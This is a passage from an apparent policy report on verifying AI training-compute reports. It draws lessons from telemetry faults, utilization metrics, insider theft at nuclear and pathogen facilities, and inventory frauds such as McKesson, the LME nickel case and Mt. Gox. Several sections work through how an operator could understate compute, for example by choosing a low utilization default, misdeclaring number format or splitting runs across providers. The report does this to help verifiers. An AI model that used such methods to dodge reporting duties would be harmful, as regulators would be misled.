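Missing readings are also hard to interpret. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines faults at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, in which a GPU suddenly loses its connection to the host. In the five incidents with complete data, temperature, power and utilization often looked normal until the fault, and then some or all of the device's readings disappeared. The monitoring software can keep reporting on the other GPUs in the same machine, so the loss is easy to mistake for a minor data problem. Incomplete archives are also common. The researchers had so far assembled complete monitoring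 records for 15 of the 69 GPU incidents in the centre's catalogue.

An auditor who assumed every gap was concealment would therefore accuse many honest operators. The scheduler log can help explain a gap. At Göttingen, an automatic health check runs every 30 minutes, and the scheduler stops sending work to a machine that fails it. If a machine's readings are missing for a week while the scheduler keeps giving it jobs, a disconnected GPU is not a convincing explanation.

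Logging gaps from ordinary hardware faults could also hide a small undeclared job, but only a fraction of a large run. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has one hardware failure every 30 minutes, or 1,440 in 30 days. Even if each failure stopped an eight-chip server from logging for a full day, the gaps would total about 276,000 accelerator-hours. The undeclared run on 10,000 chips uses 7.2 million, roughly 26 times as many.

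### Two meanings of utilization

Even accurate telemetry can produce a wrong FLOP total, because "utilization" can mean two different quantities. The compute formula uses the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a job achieved. But the "GPU utilization" that standard monitoring tools commonly report is the share of time in which the chip was running any program, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains. By that measure, a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can show utilization close to 100 per cent.

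An operator who put that figure into the formula would overstate its compute, perhaps by a factor of two or more. If a verifier finds 95 per cent on a monitoring screen and 40 per cent in the compute report, both figures can be correct, so the difference alone does not show that anyone lied.

Developers usually rely on their training software to estimate the share of peak arithmetic a job achieves. The software calculates how many operations the model should need and divides by the time taken. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, found that such figures were often missing and sometimes badly wrong. In one group of large internal clusters, jobs accounting for about 80 per cent of GPU-hours had no figure.

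The engineers built an alternative from two readings on the chip. One is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are active, and the other is the clock speed:

utilization ≈ share of active cycles × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

An H100's matrix units run at up to 1,830 megahertz for the 16-bit arithmetic in common use. If they are active in half of all cycles while the clock runs at 1,464 megahertz, which is 80 per cent of that maximum, utilization is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Across 608 training jobs, estimates made this way differed from the software's figures by an average of 6.2 percentage points. For the largest jobs, those on 768 GPUs or more, average differences were below five points.

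Some of the disagreements came from mistakes. One job on 288 GPUs was logged at 54 per cent utilization, which made it look like one of the best performers in the fleet, but the chip counters measured 26 per cent. The software had assumed that parts of the model were four times as wide as they were, so it counted about three times too many operations. Another job was logged at 26 per cent against a measured 34 per cent because the formula left out operations that the chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that actually used 1.5 × 10^25 because the declaration left out these repeated operations.

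These errors could all have been unintentional. An auditor who finds a large discrepancy should check the formula before suspecting fraud, though a dishonest developer could use a faulty formula as an excuse. Some of the errors raised the total and others lowered it, whereas a developer trying to stay under a threshold would want errors that lower it. Many mistakes that all favour the developer would be more suspicious than one very large mistake.

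The counter-based estimate also requires the verifier to know the number format, because the counters measure how busy the matrix units were regardless of format. Because 8-bit arithmetic runs at twice the 16-bit rate, a developer who trained with 8-bit numbers but declared 16-bit ones would halve the reported FLOP total without altering the counter readings.

### Where discretion ends and falsehood begins

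An operator can also lower its reported total without altering any log entry. Take the run on 10,000 accelerators again, with the same 7.2 million accelerator-hours:

- At 40 per cent utilization, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.
- At 30 per cent, it is 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP.

The lower assumption cuts the reported compute by 25 per cent, which puts the run below the EU threshold. The scheduler log, the invoices and the chip count are all still accurate, so comparing them will not reveal the difference.

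Whether the report is false depends on what the operator knew. If its engineers measured 40 per cent utilization and it reported 30, it misreported a fact, but if nobody measured utilization, 30 per cent may be a fair estimate. Avellar and Grunewald would let cloud providers combine billed accelerator-hours with a default utilization when they haven't measured it. They would also have providers check that the jobs attributed to customers add up to the total hours billed. That check would catch missing hours but would not test the default. A regulator that lets each operator choose its own default gives operators considerable control over the result, and would do better to set one default for everybody or require a measurement.

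The European Commission's 30 per cent tolerance does not remove the problem. If the true figure is 40 per cent and the developer reports 30, actual compute is 33 per cent above the reported amount, slightly outside the tolerance. If the developer reports 31 per cent instead, the difference falls to 29 per cent, inside the tolerance, and the reported total of about 0.80 × 10^25 FLOP is still below the threshold. The Commission asks for a best judgement, so choosing 31 per cent because it gives a convenient answer would break the rule, but that motive would be difficult to prove without internal messages or a witness.

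Developers also have some discretion over what counts as one training run. Suppose a developer uses 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, dislikes the results, changes the training data and uses another 0.6 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines let it leave out the failed attempt if it discarded the first model and started again. If it instead continued training the first model, the sensible reading is that both amounts count. The scheduler log would contain two jobs of the same size in either case, so a verifier needs evidence of whether the second job started from the first model.

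Customers who split a run across several providers create a similar difficulty. This is lawful, and a customer may do it to get a better price or because no single provider has enough free chips. Each provider's records can be accurate and complete for its own machines while none of them shows the whole run. The customer makes a false report if it later describes the parts as unrelated.

Heim and colleagues are not very worried about this form of evasion. They argue that each new generation of leading models needs roughly ten times as much compute as the last, so a customer would have to divide a run among more than ten providers to stay under a threshold set slightly above current models. Few providers have that much capacity. The argument holds for a threshold near the frontier, but not for the EU's lower one. Three providers that each supplied about 3,200 H100s for 30 days could together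 host a run at that threshold, and each would see only a third of it.

Sharing information between providers would close much of this gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system modelled on the one financial institutions use to compare signs of fraud. Heim and colleagues also favour an exchange between providers but note that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. Even with a working exchange, providers would have to identify when different company names belong to the same customer.

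### Stolen computing time

Most documented misuse of computing time involves people mining cryptocurrency with machines and electricity that somebody else pays for. According to the US Department of Justice, Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, a payment-processing company in Minnesota, in February 2020, then used the company's Amazon Web Services account to mine cryptocurrency without permission between December 2020 and May 2021. He apparently still had access to the account at least ten months after he resigned.

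Amazon's records presumably attributed the machines to the right account, but they could not show that the person using them was unauthorized. CryptoPotato's *Cryptojacking Scandal* reports that Digital River's reviewers noticed unusual fees and traced the activity to Armbrust's internet address. He had run the mining software between 6 p.m. and 7 a.m. The mining cost Digital River $45,270 and earned him $5,895. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

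Insiders at research institutions have misused computers in the same way. Russian authorities prosecuted staff for mining cryptocurrency at the Sarov nuclear centre, and the US National Science Foundation reported a case in 2014 involving supercomputers it had funded.

Customers and outsiders have also misused computing to mine cryptocurrency, sometimes on a larger scale. Charles Parks received a year and a day in prison after he defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. US prosecutors also allege, in a case that has not yet gone to trial, that two Canadians stole login details and mined on university computers between 2016 and 2019, as Cybernews' *Canadian hackers accused of hijacking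 university computers to mine cryptocurrency* reports. A usage log misattributes a job run under a stolen login to the legitimate user, even if nobody edits the log.

These amounts are small compared with a large training run. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, Armbrust's $45,270 would buy about 15,000 hours, or 0.2 per cent of the 7.2 million hours in the 10,000-chip example. The value of the computing Parks took would buy nearly 1.2 million hours. On H100s at 40 per cent utilization, that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold. That is a lot for one dishonest customer to obtain, though he took it from two providers and used it for mining.

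None of these is a proven case of an AI developer falsifying a compute report to a regulator, and it is not clear that one exists. The lack of a known case would be weak evidence that developers report honestly. Legal duties tied to training compute are recent, so regulators have had little time to find violations. Regulators also rely heavily on figures that developers supply, and a well-made false report would look like an honest one.

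It would be equally weak evidence of successful concealment. Crossing the EU threshold brings extra duties but does not prohibit the model, and some developers may find it cheaper to comply than to risk being caught. They might decide differently under a treaty or law that capped training outright.

The mining cases are also a poor guide to how such a falsification would be discovered. Digital River investigated because it was paying for computing it had not authorised. A developer that hides its own training run already expects the bill and has no reason to report it.

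## Insider theft from nuclear and pathogen stocks

Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories have had to account for dangerous stock for decades, so they offer more evidence about dishonest insiders than the AI industry does. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Bunn and Sagan suspect insiders in the remaining cases too, because the material disappeared without anyone noticing.

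### Theft within tolerance

Accounts can balance while somebody is stealing if they make room for losses. Chemical processing leaves some material in pipes, filters and waste, so a plant accepts that slightly less will come out than went in. In theft within tolerance, an insider takes no more than the unused part of this allowance:

room for theft = allowed loss − actual loss

Suppose a plant allows a loss of 3 per cent and a worker processes 10 kilograms of uranium. The plant will accept a loss of up to 300 grams. If only 200 grams really go to waste, the worker can steal the other 100 grams without exceeding the limit, and could steal more by wasting less.

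In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole highly enriched uranium from Luch, a nuclear research and production plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe his theft as the first significant case of nuclear trafficking in the former Soviet Union. Highly enriched uranium contains a large share of the isotope uranium-235, about 90 per cent at Luch, and can be used in a bomb.

Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked at Luch for more than 25 years. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, he weighed the uranium, accounted for it and dispensed it to research teams. He therefore had the opportunity to take uranium and also recorded the figures that might have revealed the loss.

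Smirnov explained the theft in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. Inflation had made his salary nearly worthless, and he had read a newspaper article about people who stole about 1,200 grams of uranium. The plant's accounts allowed for "irretrievable losses" of around 3 per cent, and he reckoned that if he worked neatly he could keep about 1 per cent a month for himself.

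Between May and September he carried out one or two small vials at a time, each holding roughly 60 grams. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched his bag. He stopped when he thought he had matched the amount in the article, but investigators found that he had 1,538 grams.

He said the removals lasted three and a half months, which averages about 440 grams a month. If that was 1 per cent of what he handled, he was processing about 44 kilograms a month, and the accounting system would have allowed a monthly loss of 1.3 kilograms. These figures are rough. In a later interview for PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*, he claimed he could have taken the full 3 per cent unnoticed.

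Nobody discovered the theft through the accounts. In October Smirnov went to the railway station with the uranium, planning to look for a buyer in Moscow, and met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from another factory. The police arrested the whole group, and Smirnov told them what was in his lead containers. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which the police suspected Smirnov of stealing equipment from Luch. In both versions, the police were investigating other thefts. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

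Russian prosecutors put more emphasis on gaps in the records. Mytsykov (1995), in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, written while he was an aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, explains that Smirnov exploited a lack of accounting and took surplus uranium that nobody had recorded. This may be the same weakness described differently, because once the accounts had written off 3 per cent as lost, any part of it that a careful worker saved was in the laboratory but missing from the records. Smirnov told Frontline that the plant could not add the recovered uranium back into its totals.

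A plant must know its normal losses before it can narrow the allowance. Mytsykov reports that Mayak, a much larger Russian plant, had used its past results to calculate a normal loss of 0.08 to 0.85 per cent, or 0.8 to 8.5 kilograms per tonne of material. The 7.7-kilogram difference is five times what Smirnov stole. Any earlier thefts would also have raised the past losses, making a limit based on them more generous.

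Smirnov's is the only case discussed here in which the thief demonstrably used a loss allowance to hide the theft. The theft also depended on unguarded exits, so the case doesn't show that the allowance alone would have been enough.

### The missing baseline

An allowance weakens an account that otherwise works, but some stocks have no working account because nobody ever made a complete inventory. Without that baseline, a later count cannot reveal a loss.

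Mytsykov describes a theft at Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons centre. A storekeeper named Yatsevich, working with an engineer at the plant, stole 5.5 kilograms of unenriched uranium, along with platinum, titanium and 49.5 kilograms of tantalum. Investigators could not establish a shortage or a surplus of anything in the store because the staff had not conducted an inventory. They could prove that Yatsevich had stolen particular goods, but they could not determine from the store's records whether he had taken anything else.

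The same problem came to light at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, a biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In January 2009 a spot check found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a virus that can infect people, in a box listed as holding 16. The institute suspended most of its work on dangerous pathogens and spent nearly four months searching 335 freezers and refrigerators. CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* reports that staff found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials, equal to about 13 per cent of the roughly 70,000 items on record.

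Most of the extra vials came from researchers who had retired or left, and some dated from the Korean War. In a memo quoted in Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* (2009), the institute's commander also blamed accounting and transcription errors. He wrote before the search that there were probably more unrecorded vials.

The institute had been checking only that it could find every item listed in its database. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*, institute officials thought this was enough, but the Army wanted them to start from the freezers and match every item there to the database. The box with 20 samples would pass the institute's check because all 16 listed samples were present. Stealing the four extra samples would have removed the discrepancy between the box and its label.

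The search found nothing missing from the catalogued items, but the institute only began the catalogue in 2005, so the search could not detect anything that had left the building earlier. The institute had also discovered in 2008 that three vials of the encephalitis virus were missing. Army investigators concluded that staff had probably used them up without recording it, which is plausible, but no one can confirm it without a record.

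On 1 July 2014, a scientist discovered an even older gap at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. He worked for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had laboratories on the site, and was preparing for a move when he opened some cardboard boxes in a shared cold room. The FDA (2016) counted 327 vials, six of them labelled as variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The labels dated from 1946 to 1964. The world had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and the World Health Organization had recommended that only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the virus.

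The CDC (2014), the US public health agency that investigated with the FBI, confirmed that all six vials contained genetic material from the virus and that at least two still held viable virus. The cold room had no access log or inventory, and as far as the staff knew, nobody had ever locked it. Investigators could not work out who owned the boxes.

The only hint of a larger collection was the labels on the boxes, which skipped from IIC to IIF, so the CDC concluded that at least two boxes might be unaccounted for. Somebody might have destroyed, moved or stolen them decades ago, or they may never have existed. A complete inventory from 1980 would probably have settled the matter, but the FDA acknowledges that it did not make one then or in 2003, when new federal controls on dangerous pathogens took effect.

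The FDA's remedies are mostly about ownership. Departing scientists must now transfer their dangerous samples to a named colleague or destroy them, and one person must take responsibility for each shared storage unit. The agency also searched places where it did not expect to find pathogens, the only kind of search that could have found these vials. A scientist quoted in *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014) doubted that even a full count would find every forgotten sample, so the search may still not be enough.

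### Poor records and proven theft

Smirnov and Yatsevich were thieves, and investigators recovered what Smirnov took. The two pathogen finds in Maryland establish only that the institutions did not know what they had, and neither provides evidence that an insider stole anything.

The spot check was part of a security programme that the Army introduced after the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The 9,200 vials are not evidence for or against the FBI's conclusion.

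Most unrecorded stock probably has an innocent explanation. After the smallpox discovery, US agencies searched more than 4,000 facilities and checked the inventory and records for over 40 million samples. The US government's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the United States* (2014) lists 27 cases in which staff found dangerous pathogens or toxins without the required registration. None led to an FBI investigation. This figure cannot be compared directly with the Army institute's 13 per cent, because it counts only unregistered finds of the most tightly regulated agents, whereas the Army counted every unrecorded vial.

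However, the FBI was looking at material that was still there, so the 27 finds could not include any unrecorded vial that somebody had already removed. The searches are good evidence that unrecorded stock has usually just been forgotten, but much weaker evidence that none was ever stolen.

### What the insider guides recommend

Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from mistakes at nuclear sites, banks, intelligence agencies and elsewhere. The evidence behind them varies a good deal.

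| Lesson from Bunn and Sagan | Main evidence | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Insider problems can happen in your own organisation | Bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi and Ahmed Wali Karzai; soldiers plotted against Pervez Musharraf | Several cases |
| Background checks do not solve the problem | Smirnov; the spy Aldrich Ames; a Belfast bank robbery in which thieves coerced managers | Several cases |
| Colleagues may not act on warning signs | The 2009 Fort Hood shooting; a nuclear-plant worker later arrested in Yemen | Two cases and a study of computer sabotage |
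| Insiders may conspire | An attempted theft of 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in Russia; the bank robbery; the Gandhi killing | Several cases and a crime database |
| No single protection is enough | Trials of 120 types of seal and of a radiation detector | Tests, not thefts |
| Workplace culture and grievances matter | Lax security at Russian and US nuclear sites; computer sabotage | Several cases and a study |
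| Insiders know how to get round security | The FBI spy Robert Hanssen | One main case and two studies |
| Staff do not always follow security rules | Guards who slept on duty or cheated in security exercises | Several cases |
| Insiders can do harm without malice | Ivins; a CIA director who kept secrets on an insecure computer | Several cases, some disputed |
| Prepare for prevention to fail | The Fukushima nuclear accident | One accident, with no insider |

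Bunn and Sagan chose these cases to illustrate mistakes, so the number of cases behind a lesson is a poor guide to how common the mistake is. The lesson about conspiracies has some better evidence, because groups of insiders committed about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated an insider conspiracy as a highly credible threat. In the same database, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, so an AI developer cannot assume that hiring more guards will make its storerooms safer.

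The lesson about single protections also applies to hardware. In the study of 120 types of seal, researchers could defeat every type, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection detecting it. A verifier who finds an intact seal on a crate of accelerators should still seek other evidence of what is inside.

At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, the security contractor told its guards in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The company received top marks and $2.2 million in bonuses. A stock count that staff know about well beforehand has the same weakness. They might use the time to prepare dummy servers, as allegedly happened before the Super Micro inspections.

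None of the ten lessons is about stock accounts. Bunn and Sagan cite Smirnov to show that a trusted employee can become a thief, not to show how his employer's loss allowance helped him. The evidence for the accounting lesson therefore comes mainly from the Smirnov case and from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance.

The IAEA's *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020) identifies three advantages that insiders may have: access, authority and knowledge. Sometimes one is enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely visits a plant might still have the authority to issue a false delivery order. The guide also warns that insiders may steal over a long period, either by falsifying records to cover repeated small removals or by taking amounts too small for the measuring system to detect, which is close to what Smirnov did.

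In separate guidance on nuclear accounting, the IAEA recommends that regulators decide how much missing material a plant must be able to detect and how quickly. The accounts should reveal both abrupt theft, in which an insider takes everything at once, and protracted theft, in which the insider takes small amounts on several occasions. Accounting staff should need the security department's permission to access alarms and detectors, and security staff should not have free access to the accounts. If the figures look wrong, the plant should investigate promptly and hold an emergency inventory if necessary.

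Separating accounting from security would not have been enough at Luch, because Smirnov both weighed and recorded the uranium. A second person at the scales might have stopped him, but only if that person was honest. The 2020 guide also states that most non-violent insiders are expected to give up if they think they will be identified. Smirnov told Frontline that he would have realised he could not continue if anyone had suspected him, though his recollection is evidence from only one case.

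The IAEA's recommendations are not binding. They reflect a consensus among experts from its member states, so readers cannot trace each one to particular thefts in the way Bunn and Sagan's footnotes allow.

### How well the cases fit chips and compute

Smirnov's method doesn't transfer to a count of installed chips. Uranium in process is a bulk material that staff have to weigh, and every weighing has some error. But chips are discrete and numbered, so if an employee takes one of an operator's 100,000 accelerators, a correct count comes to 99,999, and no reasonable allowance covers the difference.

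Disposal records can reintroduce an allowance, though. At the replacement rate in the first section, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year. If managers accepted up to 600 without question, an insider could write off 150 working chips as failures. At about $35,000 each, based on the server price in the Lui case, they would be worth roughly $5.3 million. They would be much less useful for secret training, since 150 chips running at the H100's rate and 40 per cent utilization would need more than five years to reach the EU threshold. The employer can detect such false write-offs by inspecting the serial number on every dead chip, but a uranium plant cannot do the same for material left in its pipes.

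Numbering has its own limits. The IAEA defines an item as something with a unique identity whose presence and integrity people can verify by looking. An accelerator has a unique identity, but nobody can tell by looking whether it works.

Pathogens are harder to account for than chips because they reproduce. Someone can take a trace of a living culture, leave every vial in place, and grow more elsewhere, so even a perfect vial count cannot rule out theft. Chips, like toxins such as ricin, do not reproduce. A thief who wants 100 accelerators has to remove 100, and has to substitute replicas or falsify records to hide the loss.

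The missing baseline is also less of a problem for chips, at least new ones. A manufacturer can list the serial numbers it sold to an operator, whereas no supplier could tell investigators what the cold room in Bethesda had held. The manufacturer's list becomes less useful as chips pass through resellers or move between subsidiaries. An operator that has never counted its spares could also repeat the Army institute's mistake by checking only that it can find the chips in its own inventory records. A developer hiding accelerators from a verifier would pass that check, because the hidden chips would not be in the records.

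Stealing computing time resembles the Smirnov case more than stealing chips does, but it is harder to investigate. Investigators could measure the uranium Smirnov took, but they can't measure an hour of computing after someone has used it. They have to rely mainly on the operator's logs, and if those are wrong, nobody can repeat the count, although electricity records may help.

Compute accounts also need an allowance for idle time, failed jobs and imprecise measurement. For the operator with 100,000 accelerators, a 3 per cent allowance is 2.16 million of the 72 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. That equals the output of the 3,000 hidden spares in the earlier example, which would reach the EU threshold in about 97 days. If ordinary waste used up two-thirds of the allowance, as Smirnov's figures imply for uranium, the remaining 1 per cent would reach the threshold in about 290 days.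 A monthly check that tested only whether total losses were within the 3 per cent allowance would not detect the diversion in either case.

The motives for stealing uranium and accelerators also differ. Smirnov had no buyer and hoped to make $500 at most, enough for a refrigerator and a stove. He told Frontline that workers at Luch had never thought of stealing uranium because they could not sell it immediately, as they could gold. Accelerators have a large resale market, so AI developers may have more in common with casinos and diamond mines, which, according to Bunn and Sagan, assume that some employees will steal.

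The insider-theft guides are written for institutions that want to catch the thief. Luch had good reason to want its uranium back, and the Army institute ordered its own search. If a developer's management is hiding compute from a regulator, a two-person rule does not provide an independent check, because both people work for that management.

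## Fictitious stock in warehouses and digital ledgers

Smirnov could take uranium from Luch without the theft showing in the plant's accounts, because they already allowed for the loss. Other frauds involve fictitious stock, which appears in a record but does not exist, either because it never did or because it is gone and nobody has corrected the entry. Somebody then relies on the entry when lending money, paying for the goods or certifying a company's accounts.

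A physical count separates fictitious stock from a theft that the record conceals:

discrepancy = recorded stock − counted stock

Suppose an operator's asset register lists 100,000 accelerators. If 1,000 of them never arrived, or if a thief took them without changing the register, a correct count finds 99,000, a discrepancy of 1,000. If the thief also records the 1,000 as scrapped, the register matches the count, as with the false disposals described earlier, and counting alone will not expose the theft.

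An auditor who only compares documents with one another can miss both fictitious chips and false disposals. The purchase order, receiving report and register entry may all show 1,000 chips that never arrived, because one person could have prepared all three. A false disposal form will likewise match the register's lower total.

Thieves and diverters can gain from fictitious stock, and so can a company that borrows against its hardware. The cases below are less informative about developers that understate their holdings.

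### McKesson & Robbins and the crude drug department

In December 1938 investors learned that McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company, had been reporting inventory that did not exist. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really named Philip Musica. According to Time's *Drug Mystery*, Coster ran the crude drug department with help from an assistant treasurer. Each year the department reported a profit on its foreign business, and the company added that profit to its inventories and to its receivables, money customers supposedly owed.

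Time's *After McKesson's* put the fictitious inventories at $18 million. Later accounts report about $10 million of fictitious inventory and more than $8 million of overstated receivables, so Time's figure probably combines the two.

The accounting firm Price, Waterhouse & Co. had certified the company's accounts. According to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*, Coster always made sure that the department's sales and inventory records were in excellent order. When the fraud became public, one of the firm's men exclaimed that it was "the best-run department in the business".

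The false paperwork went beyond stock lists. Most of the invented sales supposedly went through a foreign agency, W. W. Smith & Co. The auditors saw a contract in which the agency guaranteed McKesson against bad debts of up to $900,000. They also saw a guarantee from the agency's parent company, supposedly in Liverpool, and a credit report indicating that the parent could afford to pay. Each document addressed a reasonable doubt about the one before it, but the auditors could review them all without inspecting any drugs.

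Accepted auditing practice did not require it either. Auditors at the time often worked hard to verify cash but did little to verify stock worth many times more, so Price, Waterhouse could follow the standards of the day and still miss the fraud.

McKesson's treasurer, Thompson, helped uncover the truth by investigating the department. Sidney Weinberg, a McKesson director and a governor of the New York Stock Exchange, received a tip, and the exchange suspended trading in the company's shares the next morning.

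On 29 December 1938 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, ordered hearings. The resulting report, which the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarises, ran to 501 pages. The accounting profession responded to the fraud by adding two procedures to normal audits:

- Auditors should observe the stock count. A later US standard made it ordinarily necessary for the auditor to be present and to test the count as well as watch it.
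- Auditors should confirm receivables, which means asking customers directly whether they owe the money.

Both procedures give the auditor evidence from outside the company's own files. For a chip inventory, the equivalent of confirming receivables would be for the auditor to find out from the manufacturer, without going through the operator's staff, which serial numbers it sold to the operator.

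### Salad oil and bags of nickel

In the salad-oil fraud of 1963, inspectors visited the stock and were still wrong about how much there was. Anthony De Angelis ran the Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining Corporation in Bayonne, New Jersey, and borrowed heavily against soybean oil in storage tanks. Lenders believed the oil existed because a subsidiary of American Express had issued warehouse receipts for it. Inspectors found oil when they checked the tanks, but many tanks held mostly water with oil floating on top.

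Allied went bankrupt in November 1963 because De Angelis had speculated on soybean-oil prices and they fell, not because of the inspections. Creditors who went to claim the oil then discovered how little there was, and they lost well over $100 million. Allied's receipts reportedly covered more oil than official statistics showed for the entire United States, so a lender could have become suspicious without inspecting the tanks.

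The inspectors had tested real oil, but only from the part of the tank where oil was certain to be. In the Super Micro case, dummy servers were allegedly used to exploit a similar weakness.

A more recent case involved nickel stored for the London Metal Exchange (LME). Traders there buy and sell metal using warrants, documents that give the holder ownership of a particular lot in an approved warehouse. According to the LME's *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023), the metal behind nine warrants did not meet the contract's specifications. The exchange cancelled the warrants, which represented 0.14 per cent of its live nickel stock.

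Kitco's *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (2023) reports that the warrants covered 54 tonnes of nickel stored in Rotterdam. People with knowledge of the matter said the bags contained stones, and one source said the US bank JPMorgan owned the warrants. *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones* values the missing metal at about $1.3 million.

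Traders regarded these warrants as safer than ordinary shipping papers, which people in the metals business had often forged. Mining Weekly's *LME finds some nickel underlying its contracts is missing* explains that the exchange creates the warrants and transfers them digitally, but relies on warehouse companies to check the metal when it arrives. A buyer could acquire a genuine warrant through an unbroken series of genuine transfers and still own a few tonnes of stones, because the original statement about what was in the bags was false.

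The exchange already required warehouses to weigh all metal before issuing a warrant, and it acknowledged that the problem was evident from the weight of the bags, among other things. Yet Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones* reports that the warehouse company is understood to have put the material on warrant at the start of 2022, more than a year earlier. Somebody may have skipped the weighing, recorded a false weight, or replaced the nickel after an honest check. The published accounts do not show which of these happened.

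Complaints about deliveries seem to have exposed the problem. The exchange began its inquiries after learning of irregular shipments from one warehouse. In another version of the report that Kitco carried, Desai (2023) adds that the warehouse company, Access World, had delivered stones to two trading firms, Trafigura and Stratton Metals. It was not known whether those deliveries had been on warrant.

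Warehouse operators then inspected every bagged nickel warrant, while the exchange's inspectors tested samples. The London Metal Exchange's *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023) reports no further irregularities and treats this as support for the exchange's checks on arriving metal. The full inspection is decent evidence that the problem was small, but weaker evidence that the arrival checks work, since the nine bad warrants had presumably got past them.

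Weighing would also be less useful against a better imitation, such as steel, which is only slightly less dense than nickel. An inspector would probably need to test the metal itself. Home (2023) recalls in *The return of the London Metal Exchange's nickel curse* that Trafigura had taken a $577 million charge a month earlier over cargoes of supposed nickel that turned out to be steel. Trafigura alleged a systematic fraud by other companies and said it had no connection with the exchange's missing metal.

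In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 0.14 per cent is about 140 chips, too few to matter much for a large training run. The same percentage shook confidence in the exchange because buyers had assumed the figure was zero.

### Mark Karpelès and the Mt. Gox ledger

An inspector can weigh the stock in a warehouse, but customers of Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange based in Tokyo, saw only their account balances. When two customers traded, the exchange just changed the balances in its own system. Bitcoins moved on the blockchain, the public ledger of all bitcoin transfers, only when someone deposited or withdrew them. A false balance could therefore last for a long time if the exchange could pay the customers who asked for their money.

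Mark Karpelès was the sole director of the company that ran the exchange, and he could write directly to the account histories. The Tokyo High Court (2020) describes three sets of entries that he made in an account under his control:

| Period | What he added | What backed it | What he did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | $150,000 | No deposit | Bought about 18,000 bitcoins from customers and deleted 17,500 |
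| November 2011 to April 2012 | 300,000 bitcoins, in eight entries | No bitcoins on the blockchain | Sold about 300,000 to customers for $1.3 million |
| February to September 2013 | $33.5 million, in 21 entries | No deposit | Bought back about 300,000 for $29.8 million and deleted them |

The first set dealt with the debts of another exchange, which his group had bought after it lost 17,000 bitcoins. He made the second set after a French bank froze an account holding about 100 million yen, which left him worried about running out of cash. The third removed the invented bitcoins from circulation, but he had sold them for about $4 each and bought them back for about $99. Customers who had held fictitious bitcoins now held nearly $30 million in balances that no deposit had funded.

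Only the 21 dollar entries were part of the criminal charge. In March 2019 the Tokyo District Court convicted Karpelès of falsifying electronic records and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four years (Ozawa, 2019, *MtGox 'bitcoin baron' gets suspended sentence for data tampering*). The court acquitted him of embezzlement. He was not on trial for the disappearance of customers' bitcoins, which he blamed on hackers (Bloomberg, 2019, *Former Mt. Gox CEO Mark Karpeles Gets Suspended Jail Term*).

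Karpelès's lawyers argued on appeal that he could not have made unauthorised records, because a sole director decides what the company authorises. They also argued that the entries were true, since the account did have the balances he had typed in. The High Court rejected both arguments in June 2020. The company's terms required sellers to guarantee that their bitcoins were real, and its software was supposed to process trades automatically, without anyone typing in balances. Karpelès therefore had authority to add bitcoins to an account only if matching bitcoins existed on the blockchain.

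In *ＭＴＧＯＸ虚偽データ事件*, a commentary on the false-data case, the law professor Masahide Maeda (2021) agrees with the court. He warns that people easily mistake a complex digital system for an objective one. He says they should ask what the person who created the data based it on. A check of access permissions at Mt. Gox would have shown an authorised user making changes that the software allowed. The same could be true of an administrator who edits a scheduler log.

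An internal review would also have struggled to find a complete history. An employee learned of the account in February or March 2013, and Karpelès altered the account's data soon after he finished the 21 entries. He then raised the balances of very many other accounts and deleted the traces.

An outsider could have tested the balances by comparing them with the exchange's holdings:

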